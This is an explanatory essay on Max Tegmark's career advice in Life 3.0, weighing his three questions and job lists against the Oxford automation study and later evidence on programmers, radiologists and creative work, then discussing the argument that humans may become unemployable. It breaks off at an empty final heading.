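# Max Tegmark's career advice in Life 3.0 and his argument that new skills may not keep people employable

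## The career advice in Life 3.0 and the picture of AI behind it

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is a popular book about how artificial intelligence (AI) could change human life, both in the next few years and in the very long run. Its author, Max Tegmark, is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent most of his career on cosmology and turned to AI research in the 2010s. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The book's title comes from his division of life into three stages. Bacteria are Life 1.0, which cannot learn during its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn languages and trades but cannot redesign their bodies. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could redesign both its skills and its body.

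Much of the book is about the distant future, but Chapter 3 covers nearer matters: software failures, law, autonomous weapons and, in a part headed "Jobs and Wages", employment. Tegmark opens that part with a hopeful vision that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, calls "Digital Athens", in which robots do the work that slaves did in the ancient city and everyone has the leisure that Athenian citizens had. Tegmark then explains why incomes in the United States have not been heading that way, gives some career advice, and asks whether humans will eventually become unemployable, meaning unable to earn a living wage at any job because machines do all of them more cheaply. The advice is his own, but he attributes the prediction that people will become unemployable to a group he calls job pessimists, and grants only that they might be right in the long term if AI progress continues.

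### The landscape and the rising sea

Tegmark describes the picture of AI behind this advice in chapter 2, where he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. A chess program has narrow intelligence because it can accomplish only a few goals. General intelligence can accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. The book's glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans.

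Short of AGI, machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and intuition is a poor guide to which. Multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder than recognising a friend in a photograph, yet computers overtook people at arithmetic decades before they could match them at recognising images. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tegmark argues that seeing and moving feel easy, despite the enormous computation they require, because more than a quarter of the human brain is devoted to them.

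Tegmark's figure 2.2 illustrates the "landscape of human competence", a metaphor from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Each task is a place on a terrain, and its elevation represents how hard it is for a computer. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. The rising sea level represents what computers can do. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to flood the lowlands half a century earlier, displacing human calculators and record clerks, and had now reached the foothills. At that rate, he expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

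Tegmark leaves out one sentence of the passage, which the web page *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces. In that sentence, Moravec wrote that everyone lives on the mountaintops, while the rest of the terrain takes great effort to reach and only a few people work each patch. This is awkward for someone choosing a career, because abilities that nearly everybody has, such as walking across a cluttered room or reading a face, are on high ground, while some of the abilities that people spend years acquiring may be a good deal closer to the water.

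Tegmark's practical conclusion, in a 2018 TED talk available on the subtitling site Amara as *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, was to "avoid careers at the waterfront". In the same talk, he defined AGI as the point at which the flood has covered everything and machines match human intelligence at all tasks. The book's glossary uses the narrower phrase "cognitive task". The difference matters somewhat for manual work, because a machine that could reason as well as any person would still need a capable body to cut hair.

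### Why the gains from technology have gone to a few

Doing work that is hard for machines protects a worker from automation, but it does not determine how much the work pays. In the section "Technology and Inequality", Tegmark writes that Americans at almost every income level got richer together from the Second World War until the mid-1970s. Over the next four decades, most of the gains went to the top 1%, while the incomes of the poorest 90% stagnated. The average household in the bottom 90% had a net worth of about $85,000 in 2012, the same as twenty-five years earlier. The average net worth in the top 1% had more than doubled over that period, to $14 million. Debaters on the left often blame globalisation or tax cuts for the rich. Brynjolfsson and his MIT collaborator Andrew McAfee mainly blame digital technology, which they think widens inequality in three ways.

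Technology rewards education by replacing old jobs with jobs that need more skill. Tegmark reports that since the mid-1970s, salaries rose by about 25% for people with graduate degrees, while the average high school dropout took a 30% pay cut. Economists call this skill-biased technological change. It is the usual argument for skill upgrading, meaning education or retraining that moves workers into tasks that machines cannot yet do. A literature review from Open Society Foundations (2015) describes the best-known version, by the economists Claudia Goldin and Larry Katz, as a race in which technology raises the demand for skill while schools and colleges raise the supply. The payoff to a degree depends on which grows faster.

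Owners also gain at the expense of workers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee find that since 2000 a growing share of corporate income has gone to company owners and a shrinking share to employees. Digital goods strengthen the effect, because a firm can sell another copy of a program anywhere in the world at almost no cost and without hiring anyone. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had nearly the same combined revenue in 1990 as Google, Apple and Facebook had in 2014. The three technology firms employed about a ninth as many people, but investors valued them at about thirty times as much.

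Low copying costs also favour superstars. J. K. Rowling became the first billionaire author because her stories could reach billions of people as books, films and games. Scott Cook made a billion dollars from the tax program TurboTax. Hardly anyone will pay for the tenth-best tax program, so the market has room for only a modest number of winners.

In *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that education cannot explain the remarkable income growth of the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and that defenders of the education explanation add the superstar theory to fill this gap. The objection has some force against Tegmark's chapter, because his chart shows most of the gains going to the top 1%, and far more than 1% of Americans have graduate degrees. Degrees may well have raised incomes, but they cannot account for the largest gains,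 and a young person who upgrades their skills should not expect a share of those.

*Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) casts doubt on what Tegmark says about owners. In its model, production needs ordinary capital, ordinary labour and a third input, B, whose supply cannot easily grow. While B is plentiful, the economy behaves much like the textbook one with only capital and labour. Once B becomes scarce, it limits output and takes a rising share of national income. If capital and labour depend heavily enough on B, better automation can then lower both labour's share of income and the interest rate. In that case, ordinary savers do no better than ordinary workers, and a few superstars collect the gains. On this account, owning some shares is a weaker defence against automation than Tegmark's summary suggests.

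### The three questions and the lists of jobs

The advice comes next, in the section "Career Advice for Kids", which also appeared separately as a published excerpt. Tegmark encourages his own children to enter professions that machines are currently bad at, where automation therefore seems unlikely in the near future. He takes three questions from recent forecasts of job automation and suggests asking them before training for a career:

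- Does the work involve dealing with people and using social intelligence?
- Does it call for creativity and clever solutions?
- Does it take place in an unpredictable environment?

The more of Tegmark's questions can be answered yes, the better the career choice is likely to be. He doesn't weight the questions or set a passing mark. Two of them match Moravec's peaks fairly well. Social intelligence is itself a peak, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination, which are also peaks, matter most in unpredictable surroundings. The passage Tegmark quotes has no peak for creativity, and it puts theorem proving, which most mathematicians would call creative, in the foothills with chess. So the landscape supports the question about creativity less than the other two.

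Tegmark then names occupations, which fall into five groups.

| What Tegmark expects | Occupations he names |
|---|---|
| Relatively safe | Doctor, nurse, dentist, massage therapist, hairdresser, teacher, social worker, clergy member, lawyer, scientist, engineer, programmer, entrepreneur, artist |
| Already on the way out | Telemarketer, warehouse worker, cashier, train operator, baker, line cook |
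| Likely to follow soon | Drivers of trucks, buses, taxis, and Uber and Lyft cars |
| Surviving with many fewer people | Paralegal, credit analyst, loan officer, bookkeeper, tax accountant |
| Safe from machines for now, but facing brutal human competition | Writer, filmmaker, actor, athlete, fashion designer |

Hairdressing gets more yeses than bookkeeping on Tegmark's three questions. A hairdresser needs social intelligence to talk with customers and work out what vague requests mean, and some creativity to fit a cut to a particular face. The setting is also unpredictable, because customers move their heads and no two heads of hair behave alike. The answers are therefore three yeses, though the one for creativity is modest. A bookkeeper mostly deals with records, applies rules that somebody else wrote, and receives information in standard forms, so the answers are close to three noes. Bookkeeping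 may well require more schooling, but the questions measure how hard a job is for a machine. A worker can therefore spend years on skill upgrading and still end up in a job that machines can almost do.

The answers to the questions do not always match the lists. Telemarketers talk to people all day, but Tegmark expects their jobs to disappear, presumably because so many of the calls follow a script. He also expects drivers to lose their jobs soon, even though city traffic is unpredictable. Anyone answering the questions therefore has to judge how much of the working day depends on each ability.

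Tegmark's warning about writers, actors and filmmakers has a different basis, the superstar effect. They compete worldwide for a small number of places, and very few succeed. If every parent told their children to become the next J. K. Rowling or Elon Musk, he writes, almost none of the children would find it a viable career. He did not expect machines to compete seriously with writers, actors and filmmakers anytime soon. These jobs are not clearly distinct from the safe ones. Musk is an entrepreneur, and Cook made his fortune from software, but entrepreneur and programmer are both on the safe list. So is artist, and Tegmark does not explain why a painter should face less competition than a novelist. The safe list is best read as a list of jobs that seemed safe from machines but would not necessarily provide a good living.

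### Choosing a role within a profession

Tegmark says that advice about whole fields is often too crude, since many jobs will survive while machines take over many of the tasks in them. In medicine, he advises against being the radiologist who analyses the images and loses the work to IBM's Watson, an AI system that the company was then promoting for medical use. He recommends being the doctor who orders the analysis, discusses the results with the patient and decides on the treatment. In finance, he recommends being the fund manager who uses the results of algorithms to make strategic investment decisions, rather than the "quant" who runs the algorithms on the data. In law, he considers the attorney who counsels the client and argues in court safer than the paralegal who reads thousands of documents before a trial.

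In each pair, the exposed worker draws a finding from a large body of data, and the safer one takes that finding to a person or uses it to make a decision. Applied this way, the three questions are about tasks, and a job title is an unreliable guide to how safe the work is. The radiologist is the exposed worker in one pair, although "doctor" is on the safe list. The advice also assumes there will be enough of the safer roles, but Tegmark does not discuss their number. One fund manager can use the work of several quants, so replacing the quants with software would not necessarily create a need for more managers.

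### How long the advice should last

Tegmark's advice concerns only the near future. He writes of what machines are "currently" bad at and calls his safe bets "relatively" safe. He made this limit clearer the week the book came out, in the American radio show Science Friday's segment *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). The host, Ira Flatow, asked why anyone would need people if AI could do just about everything they do. Tegmark answered that parents face this question in the short term, when they give career advice, and that everybody faces it in the long term. For the short term, he repeated his advice about creative work and added "areas where people like to have a person doing the job", giving massage therapists, priests and counselors as examples.

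The book's three questions pick out work that machines do badly, so the protection they offer would shrink as machines improved. A congregation's preference for a human priest is a different kind of protection, because it may last however good the machines become. But when Flatow suggested that robots could learn to counsel people too, Tegmark did not cite this preference. He agreed that machines would do every job if AI research reached its original goal.

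Tegmark is less definite about education than he is in his advice to individuals. He asks what governments should do and describes three possible systems without choosing between them. One is the present model, with one or two decades of schooling followed by about four decades of specialised work. Another, which Marin Soljačić had explored at a 2016 workshop, would have people work for a few years, return to school for a year, and then work again. The third would make continuing education, perhaps online, a standard part of any job. Tegmark also passes on McAfee's list of policies for creating good new jobs, which includes heavy investment in research, education and infrastructure, easier migration, and incentives for entrepreneurs. The right education system depends on how long a newly learned skill keeps its value. The present model works well enough if that period is thirty years, but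 if it is only five, a year back at school takes up a large part of the time in which the skill can earn anything.

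## Where the three questions come from and how they have held up since 2017

In a note in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark credits the forecasts behind his three questions to Oxford and the consulting firm McKinsey. Economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine learning researcher Michael Osborne released the better-known Oxford forecast in 2013. For years, newspapers repeated its headline figure that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation.

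### How the Oxford study worked

According to an older theory, computers could replace people only in routine work, which a programmer can write down as rules. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had lifted this limit. They thought that with enough data, computers could do almost any task, except where engineers still faced "bottlenecks" in social intelligence, creative intelligence, or perception and manipulation, which includes handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Tegmark's questions cover the same three areas, though he refers to an "unpredictable environment" instead of perception and manipulation.

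To quantify this, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations, including those 70, by nine scores from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and trained a statistical classifier on the labelled ones. The classifier gives each occupation a number f, roughly its "automatability", and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.5 when f is zero and close to 1 when f is large. 47% of American workers were in high-risk occupations, with a probability above 0.7, and another 33% were in low-risk occupations, below 0.3.

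As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that the experts had labelled consistently, but not that they were right, since nobody had a list of jobs that computers would really take over. The 47% is also a figure for what might become technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually go.

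The averages below, from their results, show how the nine scores relate to risk.

| Tegmark's question | O\*NET score | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| Social intelligence | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |
| Creativity | Originality | 51 | 32 |
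| Creativity | Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Unpredictable environment | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| Unpredictable environment | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Unpredictable environment | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |

The social and creative scores are higher in the low-risk jobs, as the theory predicts, but the three physical scores are higher in the high-risk jobs. The study therefore offers little support for Tegmark's question about unpredictable environments. Frey and Osborne expected robots to erode the human advantage in physical work first, and in creative and social work last.

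The study helps explain why telemarketers and drivers are on Tegmark's lists of threatened jobs. Frey and Osborne judged that telemarketing needs little social intelligence, and that detailed three-dimensional maps of the road network make much of driving predictable for a car. Other scores fit his lists less well. Massage therapists, whom Tegmark calls relatively safe, scored 0.54, compared with 0.11 for hairdressers.

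Computer programmers scored 0.48, while software developers scored 0.042 for applications and 0.13 for systems software. In American job statistics, programmers mainly turn other people's designs into code, while developers also do the designing. Tegmark's term "programmer" doesn't distinguish between the two. Frey and Osborne were also more pessimistic in their text than in their scores. They wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", because large databases of code could let algorithms learn to write programs.

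The best-known reply to Frey and Osborne came in 2016 from the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Using a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks, they estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Bookkeeping clerks show why the estimates differ. Frey and Osborne rated the job almost certain to be automatable, but only about a quarter of these clerks did neither group work nor face-to-face work. This supports Tegmark's advice about choosing a role within a profession more than it supports his lists of professions.

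### Programmers

Programming is probably the best test of the advice, because AI has advanced further there than in most professions. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) uses it as a test case for that reason. On one benchmark of software engineering problems, AI systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024.

The profession as a whole has not collapsed, but its growth has slowed. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, found that growth in coding jobs fell sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that slowdowns in the industries employing coders did not explain the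 drop. SUN MEDIA's *ChatGPT衝擊* (2026) puts the earlier growth at nearly 5% a year and the shortfall over the three years since at about 500,000 jobs.

One reason for continued growth is that cheaper software attracts more buyers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that if demand rises enough, employment goes up even though each program takes less labour.

The damage is concentrated among young workers. The most detailed evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), whose lead author is the economist behind Tegmark's "Digital Athens". The paper uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% from November 2022, while in the other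 three it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they fired more of them, and base pay barely moved. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from practice, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

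None of this proves that AI caused the gap, and they do not claim that it did. The most serious objection is that the pandemic may have harmed the education of recent graduates, which could account for part of the gap. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and controlling for an occupation's share of graduates shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18% to 9%. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

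Timing is also a problem, because two papers cited by SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, date the drop in hiring to after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that controlling for exposure to interest rates leaves their estimate almost unchanged, and that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They agree that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but these occupations fell to about 17 percentage points below the old baseline.

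Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, than in the payroll data (about 2 percentage points compared with 13), although the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The headline figure is also calculated differently in the two versions. The earlier version (2025) led with 16%, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The newer 19% is unadjusted, and the earlier unadjusted figure, for July 2025, was 15%.

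One study seems to point the other way. SUN MEDIA reports that the financial technology company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,500 American firms and found that heavy spenders on AI increased their headcount by about 10% and junior hiring by about 12%. But firms that are growing anyway can afford more AI, so this is weak evidence that AI creates junior jobs.

On balance, "programmer" was a decent choice for someone who started in 2017 and is now in their thirties, but it looks much worse for someone starting today. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes a recovery in developer job listings, with a 15% rise led by senior and AI-related roles. This pattern also complicates Tegmark's advice about roles, because the safer role in each of his pairs, such as the fund manager or the courtroom attorney, is usually a senior one, and people have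 traditionally reached it by doing the kind of junior work that AI now does.

### Radiologists

Tegmark was right about the technology in radiology but has so far been wrong about the jobs. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women having mammograms. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%.

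Yet radiologists have prospered. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes were offering a record number of places in diagnostic radiology and average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. IBM, whose Watson was supposed to take over the image reading, sold most of its health data business in 2022. A student who avoided radiology on Tegmark's advice would have missed one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. The Swedish result could still mean fewer radiologists are needed per scan, and whether jobs are lost will depend on how many more scans doctors order.

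### Creativity, social skill and unpredictable places

Creative work now looks much less protected than it did in 2017. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians an automation-risk score of only 0.047 because the job involves developing new principles. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Moravec's landscape, which put theorem proving in the foothills, was a better guide here than Tegmark's question about creativity.

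Mathematics may be a special case. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to creative machines was telling a program what counts as good, and in mathematics a computer can check whether a proof is correct. No such test exists for a novel or a film. Even so, Tegmark's view that writers and actors would not face serious competition from machines "anytime soon" soon looked outdated. American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and both won contract terms that limit its use. Graphic designers, who scored a low 0.082 in the Oxford study, are in a field where the bank Goldman Sachs now sees AI hurting employment.

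AI has advanced further in some parts of social intelligence than in others. In 2013, Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs could not pass for human even in pure text, and they listed persuasion among their four measures of social intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is probably a greater concern for fundraisers and salespeople than for nurses, whose work also involves physical care and whose patients may prefer a human at the bedside.

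The question about unpredictable environments, the weakest of the three in the Oxford data, may have held up best. In the payroll study, the least exposed jobs are largely manual labour, cleaning and healthcare, and graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Frey and Osborne had predicted nearly the reverse, that computers would mainly replace low-wage workers with little schooling. But the exposure ratings measure what language models can do, so they leave out robots almost by design.

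Robots have advanced mostly where people have made the surroundings predictable. Frey and Osborne described how Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors to help its robots find their way. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, when it still employed about 1.5 million people. City streets are harder to simplify, but by 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The direction of Tegmark's prediction about taxi drivers was therefore reasonable, but "soon" was optimistic, because eight years after the book people still did nearly all American truck, bus and taxi driving.

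### What has happened to jobs overall

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in a typical month. The count depends on the reasons companies choose to give, and it leaves out young people who were never hired. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend.

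AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on total employment. In Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Neil Thompson, who directs an MIT research group on the economics of computing, attributes part of the delay to firms adopting AI more slowly than its abilities grow and to the fixed costs of deploying it, which favour large firms. Other parts of a job can also limit how much AI raises output. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Such delays help someone choosing a career, but they may not last a whole working life.

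### Advice since then

Tegmark does not seem to have published a revised list of safe jobs. Since 2023 he has put his public effort into slowing AI down. In an open letter that March, his Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". That is a question for governments and companies, and it does little to help a seventeen-year-old choose a degree.

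The economist Daniel Susskind, who works at Oxford and Stanford, takes up the parents' question in a new book, *What Should My Children Do?* In an interview reported by Kim (2026) in *AI 시대 아이에게 꼭 필요한 3가지... 옥스퍼드 경제학자의 조언*, his first piece of advice is to stop looking for jobs that AI cannot do. He gives the example of programming. Britain made coding compulsory in schools and American politicians urged people to learn it, but by April 2025 AI was writing 30% of the code in some Microsoft projects. According to Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week*, the book's reason for this advice is that we know too little about AI to pick future-proof skills.

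Susskind wants children to strengthen their basic skills so that they know enough arithmetic to catch a machine's mistakes and read critically enough to notice when a chatbot has made something up. He also wants them to use AI from primary school. He draws on a 1982 proposal by the British mathematician Wilfred Cockcroft to test pupils both with and without a calculator. Similarly, a class might interpret one poem unaided and then use AI to interpret a harder one.

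This is more cautious than Tegmark's advice, but it still involves some forecasting. Susskind would still tell a 15-year-old to take a traditional route such as medicine, because medical training teaches people which clinical problems are worth solving and whether a machine's answer makes sense. He assumes that human judgement will stay useful even if the doctor's job changes. The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026) notes how heavily the book relies on comparing AI to the calculator. That comparison is a little too comforting, because calculators never became able to set problems or mark answers, whereas computers have already checked many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026.

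## The argument that new skills will eventually stop protecting workers

A skill that machines lack protects a worker only until machines acquire it. Tegmark follows his career advice in *Life 3.0* with a section headed "Will Humans Eventually Become Unemployable?", where he reports a dispute over what happens once machines acquire such skills. Job optimists expect better new jobs to replace the automated ones, as has happened since the Luddites, English textile workers, protested against new machinery in the 1810s. Job pessimists think this time is different.

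### The job pessimists' case

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Employers pay no more for a job than it would cost to have the cheapest available person or machine do it. Wages have fallen whenever firms could move an occupation to a poorer country or give it to a cheap machine.
2. In the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced human muscle, and people moved into better-paid jobs that used their minds. Machines are now starting to replace minds too.
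3. Creative work offers no permanent refuge, because creativity is also a mental process and AI will eventually master it.
4. Nobody should count on professions that don't exist yet, because past technology created few large new ones.
5. Eventually no job will be left that humans can do more cheaply than machines, and wages will fall far below the cost of living.

The limit in the first step applies per unit of work, not per hour. If a cleaning robot costs $5 an hour and works half as fast as a person, a human cleaner can still charge up to $10 an hour. The last step also doesn't follow from the first four alone. Machines that could do every job would push wages below the cost of living only if machine labour became cheap enough, which the pessimists assume will happen.

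Tegmark thinks that if AI progress continues, the optimists might be right in the short term and the pessimists in the long term. He agrees with the pessimists that the main trend is not a move into new professions. In his view, workers are crowding into the work that machines cannot yet take over, which includes both software development and massage therapy.

### Better or cheaper

The pessimists in the book predict that machines will do every job more *cheaply*. In his 2018 TED talk, available on Amara, Tegmark instead discusses whether machines will do every job *better*. He argues that people who think humans will always be better at some jobs "are simply saying that we'll never get AGI". This follows from the talk's definition of AGI, which covers all tasks. People might still be employed after AGI, however, and Tegmark immediately concedes that "we might still choose to have some human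 jobs". Later in the talk, he asks what role humans should have if machines do everything "better and cheaper", which adds cost as a second condition.

Tegmark uses brain simulation to show that a machine able to do a person's job may still cost too much to replace them. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain are typically around 10^17 operations a second. The Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, had roughly that power and cost about $300 million. Over five years of continuous use, the purchase price alone comes to nearly $7,000 an hour. Tegmark points out that even with the right software, an employer would profit from the simulated worker only if renting the machine cost less than the human's hourly pay. Computing has become much cheaper since, and today's AI does not work by simulating brains, but employers still have to compare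 the machine's cost with the worker's pay.

Machines that do physical work also need bodies, which add to their cost. Under the book's narrower, cognitive definition of AGI, someone could expect AGI soon and still expect human plumbers to be better than robots for years. Someone who expects AGI soon under the talk's definition could not expect plumbers to keep that advantage, but could still expect them to be cheaper than robots.

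Customers may also want a human to do the work. In their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this the strongest reason that human labour won't disappear soon. People go to plays and sporting events to see what other people can do, and regulars choose a bar partly for its hospitality. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last if a machine were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that emulates the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human. His point is stronger for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, than for football, where spectators come to watch people play. At least some jobs could therefore survive AGI, and one can expect this without denying that AGI is possible.

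### Has new technology created new occupations?

A chart in the book supports the pessimists' fourth step. It sorts the 149 million Americans who had a job in 2015 into 535 official occupational categories, ranked by size. The highest-ranked occupation created by computer technology is software developer, in 21st place with less than 1% of all jobs. Most of the other occupations already existed a century earlier.

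In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compared successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on its forms. They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the bureau had added since 1940.

Both results can be true, because the chart uses a few hundred broad categories, while the index has about 30,000 narrow titles. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, but published statistics include these workers under "miscellaneous personal appearance workers". A paediatric orthodontist counts as a dentist. The work inside an old category can change a lot without changing the category's place on Tegmark's chart. The two sources also differ in what counts as new, since Tegmark uses the chart to look for occupations that computers created, while the index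 includes sommeliers and drama therapists, whose titles have little to do with technology.

The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each narrow title. Autor and colleagues multiply the share of new titles in a broad occupation by its total employment. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles were new and it employed a million people, they would estimate that 600,000 of those people did new work. When they tested the method on detailed records from 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles had more of their workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one.

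*New Frontiers* weakens the claim that new work is rare, but only partly supports the optimists' hope that it will be better. Before 1980, many new job titles were in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, new work has mostly appeared in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid personal and health services. Autor and colleagues also used patents to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from inventions that do its workers' tasks. The first kind led to new job titles and more employment, while the second created no new work and reduced employment, and this reduction seems to have grown since 1980.

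Past job creation is also limited evidence about what would happen with AGI. New jobs have employed people because no machine could do them when they first appeared. An AI able to learn any task could learn new jobs too, so creating more occupations would not by itself keep people employed.

### The horse analogy

Tegmark imagines a conversation between two horses in 1900 to illustrate the risk of relying on history, building on a comparison by the economist Gregory Clark. One horse sees an early car and worries about unemployment. The other calls this Luddism and replies that horses got more and better jobs after steam engines and trains took their old ones. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

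Brynjolfsson and McAfee trace the comparison to the economist Wassily Leontief, who made it in 1983. They add that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Those sixty years of growth alongside new technology did not predict the effect of the combustion engine. This history is a fair reason to doubt that human jobs are safe because they have always come back before, but it doesn't show that AI will affect workers as the engine affected horses.

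Unlike horses, humans own property, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee think could keep people economically important even if their labour lost its value. But this reply concerns income more than jobs, since someone who lives comfortably on dividends may still be unemployable in the book's sense. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Voting is more relevant to employment, because voters can elect legislatures that restrict job-destroying technology, and people can revolt if voting fails.

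People can also retrain, whereas horses had little to offer besides muscle. Farm workers' children could learn factory work, and their grandchildren could learn bookkeeping. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend giving workers valuable skills for now, because machines will not soon learn every job. This reply works as long as that remains true, but the pessimists are arguing about what happens afterwards.

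According to Tegmark, the number of horses has more than tripled since 1960 because people keep them for fun, sport and companionship. He sees this as a hopeful sign that humans could live well without jobs.

### Comparative advantage and the limit on wages

Economists have an older reason to doubt that machines would leave people with nothing to do. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a worker who is worse than others at everything can still gain by doing what they are least bad at. The example below uses invented numbers.

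| Worker | Code per hour | Care per hour | Code given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as the human at code but only 10 times as productive at care, so it makes sense for the human to do care. In an hour, the human produces 2 units of care. This saves the AI six minutes, in which it can write 10 units of code. The human would have written only 1 unit of code in that hour.

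So the human has a job, but it may not pay much. If anyone can rent the AI for r dollars an hour, nobody will pay the human more than r/10 for an hour's work, because the AI can provide the same 2 units of care in a tenth of an hour. The human's wage is then at most $20 an hour if r is $200, and at most $1 if r is $10. The human has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but an American earning $1 an hour at today's prices would count as unemployable, even if there were plenty of work available.

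The example assumes that customers accept care from either a human or an AI, that r includes the cost of any robot body, and that no law reserves care for humans. Most importantly, it assumes that firms can rent as much AI as they like at the same price. If AI were scarce, firms would use it for coding and its rent would stay high, so people could earn a good living from care, but they lose that protection when the AI can be copied cheaply.

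A fall in the wage from $20 to $1 may also be less harmful than it looks, because the prices of AI-made goods fall too. At either wage, an hour's pay buys 2 units of care or 10 units of code. The worker can afford less of anything that AI doesn't make cheaper, which could include land. The pessimists' prediction about the cost of living therefore depends on whether housing, food and energy stay expensive while machine labour becomes cheap.

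### What economists' models add

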